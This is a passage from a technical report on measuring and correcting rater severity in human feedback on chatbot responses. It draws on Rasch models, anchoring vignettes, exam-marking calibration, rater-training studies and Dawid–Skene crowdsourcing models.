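This is the threshold model with t = δ + ρ + τ and the same discrimination for every rater. Giving each rater a separate τ adds nothing, because ρ and τ both move the same boundary.

The usual estimation method also gives no finite quality estimate for a response with a single label. It sets quality so that the expected number of approvals equals the observed number. After one "good" label, the expected number is P(good), which equals 1 only if the quality is infinite. Exam data contain a few such cases, such as the nine examinees in Eckes's data who received the top level on every criterion and the nine who received the bottom level. When each chatbot response gets one thumbs up or down, every response has this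 problem.

We can avoid infinite estimates by assuming something about how quality varies. Suppose it follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that we already know the raters' thresholds. The most probable quality after one label is then:

| Label | From the lenient rater (t = −1) | From the strict rater (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Bad | −0.60 | −0.23 |

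A "bad" label from the lenient rater moves the estimate more than twice as far as one from the strict rater. This correction requires knowing the raters' thresholds, which we can't estimate without further assumptions if only one rater labels each response.

### Raters who differ in more than severity

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the many-facet model assumes all raters are equally consistent. Generalised versions multiply the right side of the formula by each rater's discrimination, a, which for good-or-bad labels restores the full threshold model. The evidence for a response's quality is then a count of approvals weighted by discrimination, so an approval from a rater with a = 2 counts four times as much as one from a rater with a = 0.5.

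Adding discrimination also means that one rater may be stricter than another with some responses and more lenient with others. For example, the careless rater in the earlier table is more lenient than the reference rater with poor responses and stricter with good ones, even though both have t = 0.

Mignemi and colleagues also model how a rater can be unusually hard on one subject, be influenced by the subject they rated just before, and become more or less discriminating during a session. A model like this could measure the order and fatigue effects that researchers suspect in chatbot ratings, if the data record the order in which each rater judged the responses.

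Another problem is that several ratings of the same piece of work are not independent evidence about whoever produced it. Suppose 50 people rate one summary written by a language model. We learn a lot about that summary but much less about how well the model summarises articles in general, because it may have done unusually well on that article by chance. Molenaar et al. (2021) note that a severity term does not account for this dependence, and that ignoring it makes assessments look more reliable than they are.

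The hierarchical rater model deals with this in two stages. As Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, set it up, each piece of work has an unobserved ideal rating ξ, which depends on the ability of the person who produced it. Each rater then reports that ideal rating with some bias and noise:

P(rating = k) ∝ exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

In the hierarchical rater model, φ is the rater's bias, negative for a severe rater, and ψ measures the rater's inconsistency. If the ideal rating is 3 on a five-point scale, a rater with φ = −0.5 and ψ = 0.5 will give a 2 or a 3 about equally often, and seldom anything else. Adding raters improves the estimate of the ideal rating for that piece of work, but doesn't show how its producer would do on another task. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre suggested replacing the single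 ideal rating with the full set of possible ratings, each with a probability of being the ideal one.

Casabianca's *Hierarchical Rater Models* covers extensions that use signal detection theory. Models of this kind give each rater a sensitivity and a set of criteria, much like d′ and c, but estimate the correct category from the ratings instead of taking it from an independent standard. Crowdsourcing researchers similarly infer correct labels with confusion-matrix models.

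Raters' thresholds can also drift over time. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) divides the work into periods, such as days, and assumes that a rater's severity in each period is normally distributed around their severity in the previous one. The model estimates the standard deviation of these changes for each rater to show which raters are drifting. In simulations with two raters per essay, linking the periods cut the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. The simulated raters drifted as the model assumes, so the gain with real raters could be smaller.

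### Scale use in surveys

Survey respondents often rate different things, as when customers report how satisfied they are with their own purchases. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, began by observing that some respondents use only the middle of a scale while others keep to one end, and that these habits can bias correlations between answers. If opinions on two questions are unrelated and have a variance of 1, while respondents' offsets have a variance of 0.5, the scores will have a correlation of 0.33 only because generous respondents give both questions high scores.

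Their model gives respondent i a location b_i and a scale s_i, which correspond to the offset and slope used elsewhere in this report:

latent answer = μ_j + b_i + s_i · z_ij

where μ_j is the average answer to question j and z_ij is how far the respondent's own opinion departs from it. Fixed cut points, the same for everyone, turn the latent answer into a score. The model therefore needs only two numbers per respondent, where separate thresholds on a seven-point scale would need six.

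The model uses all of a respondent's answers together to separate habits from opinions. Someone who gives high scores to everything gets a high location. This is right only if respondents differ little in overall satisfaction, because a customer who was delighted with everything would give the same scores. Thumbs-up clicks have the same weakness when each user judges different responses. Survey researchers sometimes add anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that every respondent rates, to provide a common basis for comparison.

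### The dispute over richer models

Psychometricians disagree about what to do when the simple model doesn't fit the data. Many would add parameters until it does, while Rasch's followers would keep the model and investigate the data. Linacre writes in the Winsteps account that statisticians tend to trust the data and look for a model to explain them, whereas Rasch practitioners treat the latent variable as the truth. Data that don't fit may reveal something important, such as bored students or a wrong answer key, but they distort the picture of the quality being measured. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which applies Rasch methods to language models as raters, likewise treats poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, and not as a reason to change the model.

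To find raters who don't fit, practitioners compare each rating with the model's prediction. For good-or-bad labels, with x = 1 for good and 0 for bad, the squared surprise of one label is

z² = (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

A rater's average z², known as outfit, should be close to 1. A related statistic, infit, gives less weight to labels on responses far from the rater's threshold, where one slip can produce a very large z². In the German essay data, 16 of the 18 raters had infit values below 1.2. The other two had values of 1.30 and 1.39. Both are below a common upper limit of 1.5, but 1.39 exceeds a stricter limit of 1.3 and 1.30 is right at it.

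The main argument for the Rasch model is that it keeps comparisons between responses independent of the rater. If raters differ in discrimination, a half-unit advantage in quality multiplies the odds of approval by 4.5 for a rater with a = 3 and by 1.13 for one with a = 0.25. Both raters still rank the responses in the same order, but the size of the difference depends on the rater. The chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same argument about test questions, and also gives the counterargument that discarding questions to force equal discrimination loses information about which ones discriminate well.

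The reply is partly convincing for chatbot feedback. An exam board can retrain a rater who doesn't fit, but a company can't retrain millions of users, so it makes sense to give careless users less weight. However, low discrimination doesn't always mean carelessness. The rater in the earlier table who had a different view of quality gets a threshold of 0 and a discrimination of about 0.4 when we fit the threshold model to their approval rates. A generalised model would treat this rater as noisy, even though the rater is consistent and wants something different. Rasch practitioners would be more likely to notice, because they would look into the misfit before using the labels.

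### Relative severity and the need for links

None of these models can determine from the labels alone how strict a rater is in absolute terms, because the labels depend only on the difference between quality and threshold. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point. Eckes set the raters' average severity to zero, while others set one rater's severity to zero. With Eckes's choice, a severity of 1 means one logit stricter than the panel's average. If the whole panel is lenient, the severities look the same as they would for a strict panel, and all the responses appear better than they are. This doesn't change how the responses rank, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether they are good enough.

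The problem is worse when the raters form separate groups. In this grid, each percentage is a long-run approval rate, and a dash means the rater never saw the response.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 73% | 50% | – | – |
| Response B | 50% | 27% | – | – |
| Response C | – | – | 73% | 50% |
| Response D | – | – | 50% | 27% |

We can tell that A is one unit better than B and C is one unit better than D, and that Rater 2 is one unit stricter than Rater 1 and Rater 4 is one unit stricter than Rater 3. But we can't compare the two halves of the grid. We would see the same numbers if C were as good as A and Raters 3 and 4 had the same thresholds as Raters 1 and 2, or if C and D were two units better than that and Raters 3 and 4 were two units stricter.

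If Rater 2 also judged C, the approval rate would be 50% under the first explanation and 88% under the second, so this one extra cell would settle the matter. Adding such overlap is called linking. Raters don't all have to share responses directly, as long as a chain of shared responses connects them. In the German essay data, one rater linked the whole panel by marking two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups that nobody could compare.

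Raters linked by a chain can be compared, but the comparison may be imprecise, especially with good-or-bad labels. If two equally strict raters both label 100 responses that lie at their thresholds, they will disagree on about 50, and the estimated distance between their thresholds will have a standard error of 0.28 logits. A true difference of half a logit could easily go undetected. With 20 shared responses, the standard error rises to about 0.63.

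Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, used simulations to ask how much overlap is enough. Each simulation linked a new test to an earlier one through raters and tasks that appeared in both, and counted the link as accurate if the errors were about as low as they would be with no difference between the tests to correct. Linacre had recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks. The requirement turned out to depend on how many raters scored each answer:

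| Size of the new test | Raters per answer | Common raters plus common tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 tasks, 10 raters | 10 | 3 |
| 100 examinees, 10 tasks, 10 raters | 2 | About 6 |
| 1,000 examinees, 5 tasks, 20 raters | 4 | About 10 |
| 1,000 examinees, 5 tasks, 20 raters | 2 | About 12 |

These simulations used five-level scores, which carry more information than good-or-bad labels. At most 90% of their possible ratings were missing, compared with more than 99.9% when only one of 1,500 raters labels each response.

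Random assignment is a partial substitute for overlap. If a company assigns responses to its annotators at random, each annotator's batch will have about the same average quality, so differences in approval rates will mostly reflect severity and noise. Companies can do this with paid annotators but not with users, who choose their own prompts.

Comparing ratings from different periods also requires links between the periods. If raters become stricter as fast as a chatbot improves, the ratings look the same as if neither had changed, and a model of drift can't separate the two cases. Mixing some old responses into each new batch would reveal the difference.

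### Rescoring OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to human ratings that OpenAI had collected while studying how to train models to summarise text. The data contain 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who used a 1-to-7 scale to score summaries of 639 news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", which included human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

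Raters did not agree closely. For the 371 summaries scored by at least two people, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values partly to how often most raters gave a 7. Three raters were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale.

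The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, the top language model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, followed by another model trained on examples and then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. After correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter model also trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because their raters were lenient, while others had scored lower because their raters were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

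The paper presents the result as a proof of concept. The scale has only four criteria, many summaries had only one rater, and some estimates for individual raters come from small samples. Part of the change in ranking also occurred without any correction for raters. The larger human-feedback model had already moved up to second place under a statistical model that allowed for uneven spacing between score levels but had no rater terms.

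Another reason for caution is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each policy's ratings, because a joint model with a term for policy could not be estimated. Each model needs its own zero point, and the paper does not describe a step that puts the 19 models on one scale. If the mix of raters differed between policies, setting average severity to zero within each policy would not correct for that difference. If the mix was the same, severity would have raised or lowered every policy's scores alike, and the raw ranking should already have been roughly right.

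The second possibility may be closer to the truth, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Researchers could check this by keeping only the cases in which one rater scored all 19 summaries of an article, then comparing the policies' raw averages. Every policy would then have the same raters and articles, so if T5 still came out ahead, differences in severity would be unlikely to explain its lead.

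## Calibrating raters before and during labelling

Exam boards train examiners to apply one standard and keep checking whether they do, rather than relying on statistics alone to deal with differences in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call such prevention the first line of defence and use statistical correction for the error that remains, partly because good scoring systems are expensive to design and run. Developers of language models can use the same methods with paid annotators, but with users they can at most choose which question to ask.

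### How examiners learn a standard

To train scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, the federal education statistics agency (NCES) first gathers 200 sample responses to each question. These include the anchor papers, which show scorers what each score looks like, and the responses scorers practise on. A typical NCES team has 10 to 12 scorers, a trainer and a supervisor. The trainer and supervisor keep notes whenever a discussion leads them to refine the scoring guide.

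In the British guidance *Online standardisation of assessors*, examiners first study the mark scheme and browse real responses without seeing the official marks. They then mark responses themselves, see where their marks differed from the official ones, and read the reasons for the official marks.

Scorers then take a test. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education gives each scorer two chances to score a qualifying set accurately, and a scorer who fails can't work on that question. According to NCES's *Qualifying Sets*, each NAEP set contains 10 to 12 responses that cover the full range of scores. In some subjects the set includes high and low examples of the same score. These are the most useful for detecting severity, because a slightly strict scorer will agree with everyone else about a typical 2 but may score a low 2 as a 1.

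Examiners' standards can drift after they qualify, so the checks continue during marking. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a British government guide to school exams, describes a method called seeding. Senior examiners agree marks for a selection of responses, and most boards mix these "seeds" into on-screen marking without telling examiners which they are. An examiner whose mark for a seed is very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain. The Welsh exam board WJEC sets eight seeds for each question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. In NAEP, the US national school assessment, supervisors also re-read responses that a scorer has already scored, and lead staff at NCES, the agency that runs it, review agreement reports every day. According to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters*, a supervisor whose team needs recalibrating has a pool of 300 responses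 per question to use.

Exam boards allow some leeway on longer answers. Tes, a magazine for teachers, describes a 20-mark question on which 13, 14, 15 and 16 all count as correct, while 12 is out of tolerance. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that an examiner who falls outside the tolerance may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. These checks catch large errors but can miss steady differences in severity. If one examiner always gave such answers 13 and another always gave them 16, both would pass every check despite marking three points apart. A board could detect this by averaging each examiner's deviations from the official marks over many seeds.

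Developers who seed good-or-bad labelling must choose which responses to use as seeds. The next table shows how likely each of three hypothetical raters is to approve an obviously good seed and a borderline one.

| Rater | Obviously good (q = 4) | Borderline (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (a = 1, t = 0) | 98% | 50% |
| Strict (a = 1, t = 1) | 95% | 27% |
| Careless (a = 0.25, t = 0) | 73% | 50% |

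Obvious seeds catch careless raters but barely distinguish the strict rater from the reference rater, while borderline seeds do the reverse. Borderline seeds also have no correct answer, so a supervisor has to look at a rater's approval rate over several of them. Eight is too few, because a rule that flagged anyone who approved two or fewer of the eight would catch the strict rater 63% of the time but would also flag the reference rater 14% of the time.

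### Whether training changes severity

The best-studied method is frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what each level of performance looks like, practise on examples and hear why each example deserves its score. Roch, Woehr and colleagues concluded in *Rater training revisited* (2012), a meta-analysis covering more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor, that the method makes ratings more accurate. Accuracy here usually means closeness to experts' scores. Ratings can move closer to those scores because raters become more consistent, because their severity changes, or both.

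Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, separated these possibilities using data from 471 students. About two-thirds of the students had received 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The rest had heard the definitions of the skills they would rate and watched a general video about assessing performance. All of them then rated two filmed managers, one who performed poorly and one who performed well, on a scale from 1 to 5. The main sources of variation in their ratings were:

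| Source of variation | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two performances | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Rater's severity towards both performances | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Rater's different treatment of the two performances | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining noise | 25.4% | 39.6% |

Training mainly helped raters tell the performances apart and reduced noise. Untrained raters showed almost no general severity for training to remove, since those who were generous to one manager were no more likely to be generous to the other. The study used only two videos, so it is a weak test of whether training would help a group whose members do differ in severity.

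Trained raters were stricter on the poor performance, giving it an overall score of 2.67, compared with 2.94 from untrained raters, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. For the good performance, the difference was only about 0.1 standard deviations. Averaged over the five skills, the experts and the untrained raters both gave the poor performance 2.86, while the trained raters gave it 2.76. On individual skills, however, the trained raters were closer to the experts, with an average gap of 0.21 points, compared with 0.30 for the untrained raters. Gorman and colleagues note that the untrained group never had a practice video, so practice alone could explain some of the results.

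Studies of language exams have looked more directly at severity. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training for an English placement test at UCLA. The inexperienced raters started out more severe and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Davis (2014) cites similar findings that essay raters tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily with one another. Eckes cites other studies in which differences in severity remained after training, and one in which they persisted in groups of raters over three years.

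Other results are more encouraging. In *Re-training writing raters online*, both online and face-to-face sessions brought raters closer together in severity. The raters were already consistent before the sessions, so severity may have been the main thing left to improve. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that agreement between raters of junior doctors' teaching (intraclass correlation) rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. In the full study, raters accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in scores, and almost none of that was due to severity. Scoring specific behaviours, such as whether the teacher explicitly encouraged further learning, may have helped as much as the training did.

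Randomised trials with surgeons have found less benefit from training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed suturing and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect, although the results leaned towards an improvement. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes a trial in which eight surgeons rated a video of a simple knot. Reliability was 0.71 with training and 0.80 without it, but a trial that small could easily miss a real benefit, and there was little room to improve on such a simple task. Experience is not a reliable substitute for training. In *Grant Peer Review*, a brief programme on what the points of a rating scale mean improved agreement among both novice and experienced reviewers.

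In the terms of the threshold model, the evidence that training raises discrimination (a) is stronger than the evidence that it equalises thresholds (t). Raising discrimination alone has an odd effect on agreement. Suppose a lenient rater has t = −1, a strict rater has t = 1, and both judge a middling response with q = 0:

| Discrimination of both raters | Lenient rater approves | Strict rater approves | They agree |
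|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| a = 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| a = 3 | 95% | 5% | 9% |

As these two raters work more carefully, they agree less about middling responses. A developer who judged training only by agreement on these responses could conclude that the training had failed, even though it had made every rater's labels more informative.

### Anchoring vignettes

Surveys can't train respondents to share a standard, so political scientists found a way to measure each person's standard instead. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that mattered to them. The same people then read descriptions of several fictional characters, called anchoring vignettes, and rated how much say each character had, using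 the same five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Everyone reads the same vignettes, so if people understand the characters' situations in the same way, differences in their ratings reveal differences in how they use the scale.

All the characters lack clean drinking water. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but the government is certain to win. Suppose two respondents give these scores:

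| | Moses | Jane | Themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Respondent 1 rates their own say at 4 and Respondent 2 rates theirs at 3, but Respondent 1 reports having less say than Jane and Respondent 2 reports having more. The simplest correction replaces each person's score with its position among the vignettes: below Moses (1), equal to Moses (2), between Moses and Jane (3), equal to Jane (4) or above Jane (5). Respondent 1 then gets a 3 and Respondent 2 gets a 5, which reverses their order.

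King and colleagues also give a formula for an idealised case with continuous scores and no noise. If a respondent scores two vignettes z₁ and z₂ and gives themselves y, then

corrected score = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

This gives 0.67 for Respondent 1 and 2 for Respondent 2. Subtracting z₁ corrects for offset, which is anything the respondent adds to every score, and dividing by z₂ − z₁ corrects for slope, which is how much the respondent stretches or compresses the scale.

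The best-known application compared 430 people in two Chinese provinces with 551 people in three Mexican states. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government, although Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the result, as 40% of Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below that of Moses, a vignette character.

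King and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that took account of age, sex and education. Its estimates for China relative to Mexico, in standard deviations, were:

| Quantity | China minus Mexico |
|---|---|
| Say in government before correction | +0.670 |
| Threshold between "no say" and "little say" | −1.059 |
| Say in government after correction | −0.364 |

Chinese respondents had less say (a difference of −0.364), but their threshold for choosing a higher answer was lower by even more (−1.059). Answers depend on the distance between a person's situation and their threshold, and that distance differed by −0.364 − (−1.059) = +0.695, which is close to the uncorrected difference.

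The method assumes that everyone sees a vignette as describing the same situation, apart from random error, and that each person applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the thing being measured.

King and colleagues found in pretests that the first assumption can fail. They had considered asking how healthy someone is who can run 20 km, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km. Researchers can partly check the assumption by seeing whether people rank the vignettes in the expected order, as they did in the China and Mexico study. But the ranking would be the same if everyone in one country saw every character as slightly more powerful than people in the other country did. This difference in perception would then appear in the model as a difference in thresholds.

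Checking the correction requires an outside measure. In surveys of China and Slovakia, King and colleagues asked people how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave a random half of them an eye test. The test showed clearly worse vision in China. Uncorrected answers differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the countries, while corrected answers showed worse vision in China by 0.46 standard deviations. This supports using the method to compare averages between countries, but doesn't show that it corrects each individual's answers accurately. King and Wand later developed methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007).

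For chatbot ratings, the vignettes would be a set of responses that every annotator judges. This is a form of linking, and the method carries over with two complications. The first is that each good-or-bad label gives little information about a rater's threshold. Even if we knew the quality of the shared responses and all of them were close to the rater's threshold, seven labels from a rater with a = 1 would give a threshold estimate with a standard error of about 0.76. That is as large as the typical difference between raters implied by the PRISM ratings. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but they had five answer levels and compared whole populations.

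King and colleagues saved money by showing vignettes to only some respondents and predicting everyone's thresholds from traits such as country, age and education. In the PRISM data, traits like these appear to predict very little about how an individual rates chatbots, so each annotator would need to judge the shared responses.

Annotators may also label more carefully if they can tell which responses are shared, which would break the assumption that each annotator applies a single standard throughout. Exam boards avoid this by hiding which responses are seeds. Asking annotators to compare each response directly with an anchor may not be a good shortcut, because *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that merging the vignette and the self-rating into one comparison made survey answers less consistent and less informative.

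### How the question moves the threshold

Changing the question can shift everyone's threshold at once. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, contrast "did you have a positive experience?" with "was your experience the best you have ever had?" Both have yes-or-no answers, but far fewer experiences earn a yes to the second. If a wording raises every threshold by w, the threshold model becomes

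P(good) = σ(a(q − t − w))

Online platforms have a reason to raise w. Shan and colleagues cite figures showing that 99.3% of the ratings for an average eBay seller are positive. In the threshold model, one label gives a² · P(1 − P) of information about quality, where P is the chance of approval. This is highest when P is 50%, and at 99.3% it is about one thirty-sixth as much. A question that a typical response passes half the time is therefore much better for ranking typical responses, though an easier question would be better for finding the very worst ones.

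For *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018), Garg and Johari asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to rate paragraphs for English proficiency and coherence by choosing from a list of descriptive words. The answers show how often raters choose each word for paragraphs of different quality, and a platform can use this to word a good-or-bad question. Their *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a field test on a large online labour market, where verbal descriptions replaced a standard numeric scale. Ratings fell and became much more informative about the people being rated.

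Better wording doesn't necessarily bring raters' thresholds closer together. If w is 1 for everyone, thresholds of −1 and 1 become 0 and 2, which are just as far apart. Wording such as "the best you have ever had" could increase the distance, because raters have different past experiences to compare with. Someone who has used only weak chatbots would presumably say yes to a response that a user of better ones would reject. Developers also can't combine thumbs-up rates from before and after a change in wording without estimating w, for example by having similar raters judge the same responses under both wordings.

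### Guidelines, checklists and screening in language model projects

Language model projects vary in how much they try to standardise their raters. PRISM gave raters no guidelines, while CharacterFlywheel asked them set questions. Splitting a verdict into narrower questions like these leaves each rater less to interpret. Eckes reports that when raters had to infer a quality such as overall achievement, differences between raters accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in scores. Lian and colleagues used pass/fail questions to label 250,000 AI-generated videos for training. They cite agreement of about 89% for VisionReward, an earlier project that used yes/no checklists, and a Fleiss's κ below 0.1 in one trial of VideoScore, which used scales with several levels.

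These two figures are not directly comparable, because only κ corrects for chance agreement. Two raters who each answered yes at random 94% of the time would also agree on about 89% of questions.

The rule that turns a checklist's answers into a verdict can magnify differences between raters, as with the 16 safety questions in DICES-350. Suppose a response is judged on four criteria, and a lenient rater has a 95% chance of passing it on each, while a strict rater has a 90% chance. If the answers are independent and "good" requires all four passes, the lenient rater approves the response 81% of the time and the strict rater 66%. If three passes are enough, the figures are 99% and 95%. A developer who keeps the separate answers can change the rule later without asking anyone to label again, which is impossible with a single thumbs up or down.

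The other common approach is to select raters. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This brings the panel closer to the researchers' standard, whether or not users share it. It also rejects careful applicants with unusual thresholds, although a statistical model could make good use of their labels.

More recent proposals involve finding out why a rater differs from the others before deciding what to do. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, rewording equivalent items and randomising their order. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that show no stable opinion, rewrite questions that people interpret differently, and keep genuine disagreements.

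Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish would use a rater model to estimate each rater's severity and tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, then flag the most extreme 2.5% of raters at each end of each measure for targeted help. A percentile rule flags the same share of raters however similar they are, so it works better for deciding whom to look at first than whom to dismiss. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also note that companies that score large exams employ big pools of trained, often long-serving raters, among whom some research has found few large rater effects. AI developers often hire annotators for temporary projects, and in a smaller pool a few unusual raters can have more influence on the labels.

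Temporary annotators could still label enough shared responses for the developer to estimate their thresholds. Suppose someone labels 400 responses a day, and 5% of them are borderline responses that every rater labels without being told which ones are shared. That gives 20 shared labels a day. If a = 1 and the quality of the shared responses is known, the standard error of the estimated threshold would be about 0.45 after one day and 0.20 after five. After five days, the developer could clearly distinguish a strict rater with t = 1 from an average one, and could retrain that rater or correct for the difference.

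## Crowdsourcing models of strict, lenient and careless workers

A project on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk may have labels from hundreds of strangers and no equivalent of the official marks that exam boards use to check their examiners. Researchers on these sites usually give each item to several workers and use the pattern of agreement to estimate both the right labels and how far to trust each worker.

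### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer makes errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to chatbot feedback, the model assumes that every response is truly good or truly bad and that each worker has fixed error rates. With two labels, the worker's sensitivity α (the chance of approving a good response) and specificity β (the chance of rejecting a bad one) determine these rates. In signal detection terms, α is the hit rate and 1 − β is the false-alarm rate.

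If we knew the true labels, we could count each worker's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out which labels were probably true. We know neither, so the method alternates between them:

1. Give each response a provisional probability of being good, equal to the share of its workers who approved it.
2. Estimate p, the overall share of good responses, and each worker's error rates. A response with a probability of 67% counts as two-thirds of a good response and one-third of a bad one.
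3. Recalculate each response's probability from the error rates. If A is the chance that its workers would give these labels to a good response, and B is the chance that they would give them to a bad one, the new probability is pA / (pA + (1 − p)B).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three workers label the same 1,000 responses, half of them good. Two workers approve 88% of the good responses and 12% of the bad ones. The third is strict and approves 50% of the good ones and 1.8% of the bad ones. If the labels come out in their expected proportions, the algorithm's first round estimates the strict worker's sensitivity at 56% and specificity at 96%. Later rounds move these estimates to the correct values of 50% and 98.2%, although the algorithm is never given the correct labels.

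Without further assumptions, estimating p and the workers' error rates requires at least three workers per response. Three workers' labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent values for seven unknowns (two error rates for each worker, plus p). Two workers' labels give three values for five unknowns. A thumbs-up button that only one user can press gives one value, the approval rate, for three unknowns.

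The labels also fit a solution in which good and bad responses are swapped and the workers are usually wrong. Starting the fit from the workers' votes normally leads to the sensible solution. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out the swapped solution by requiring every worker to be more likely to approve a good response than a bad one.

### What a strict worker's label is worth

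The threshold model explains the error rates. Suppose all good responses have q = 1, all bad ones have q = −1, and every worker has a = 2. The last two columns give the strength of the evidence in each label as odds.

| Worker | Approves good | Rejects bad | "Good" label favours good | "Bad" label favours bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (t = 1) | 50% | 98.2% | 28 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Middling (t = 0) | 88% | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
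| Lenient (t = −1) | 98.2% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

A strict worker has low sensitivity and high specificity. For example, a worker who approves 50% of good responses and 1.8% of bad ones is 28 times as likely to approve a good response as a bad one. The same worker is only about twice as likely to reject a bad response as a good one, because they also reject half of the good ones.

Majority voting gives a strict worker's approval and rejection equal weight, although the approval is much stronger evidence. If one of three strict workers approves a response and two reject it, the majority verdict is "bad". But the approval multiplies the odds that the response is good by 28, and each rejection only halves them. If half of all responses are good, the odds are then about 7 to 1 that this one is good. Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three strict workers is right 75% of the time,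 while calling a response good whenever at least one of them approves is right 91% of the time. Adding more strict workers would not fix majority voting, because any odd-sized panel would still reject half of the good responses.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, worked out how much each vote should count. The log-odds that a response is good are a constant plus a weight for each worker who approved it, where

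weight = log(α / (1 − α)) + log(β / (1 − β))

Under the threshold model, this weight equals a multiplied by the distance in quality between good and bad responses. The worker's threshold cancels, as it does when we compare two responses in a Rasch model, so all three workers in the table have a weight of 4. Their thresholds affect only the constant, which determines how many approvals are enough to judge a response good. One approval should be enough from three strict workers, but two are needed from three middling workers and all three from three lenient workers.

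When workers are equally careful, majority voting correctly gives their votes equal weight, but it may require too many or too few "good" votes to label a response good. A majority is the right requirement if the workers' thresholds balance out around the midpoint between good and bad, as they would on a panel with one worker of each kind.

### Bias, error and the workers whom filters remove

Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) argued in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* that existing techniques misjudged workers because they failed to separate recoverable bias from unrecoverable error. If a worker misreads the instructions and swaps the two buttons, every label is wrong, but we could recover all the correct labels by reversing them. This is impossible for a worker who labels at random, even though half of those labels are right. The researchers' algorithm separates bias from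 error and gives each worker a single score for the quality that remains after correcting the bias.

We can only partly correct for a strict worker's bias. Once we know about it, we can stop treating the worker's rejections as strong evidence that a response is bad. But about a third of the rejected responses are good, and we need other people's labels to identify them.

Many projects use a simpler filter and drop workers who often disagree with the others. Suppose most workers are lenient, with t = −1 and a = 2. The next table shows how five kinds of worker would fare under this filter. The noisy worker is right 75% of the time on both good and bad responses, and the clicker approves 99% of responses without reading them.

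| Worker | Correct labels | Agreement with a lenient worker | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lenient worker | 74% | 73% | 4.0 |
| Strict | 74% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Noisy | 75% | 62% | 2.2 |
| Clicker | 50% | 74% | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 |

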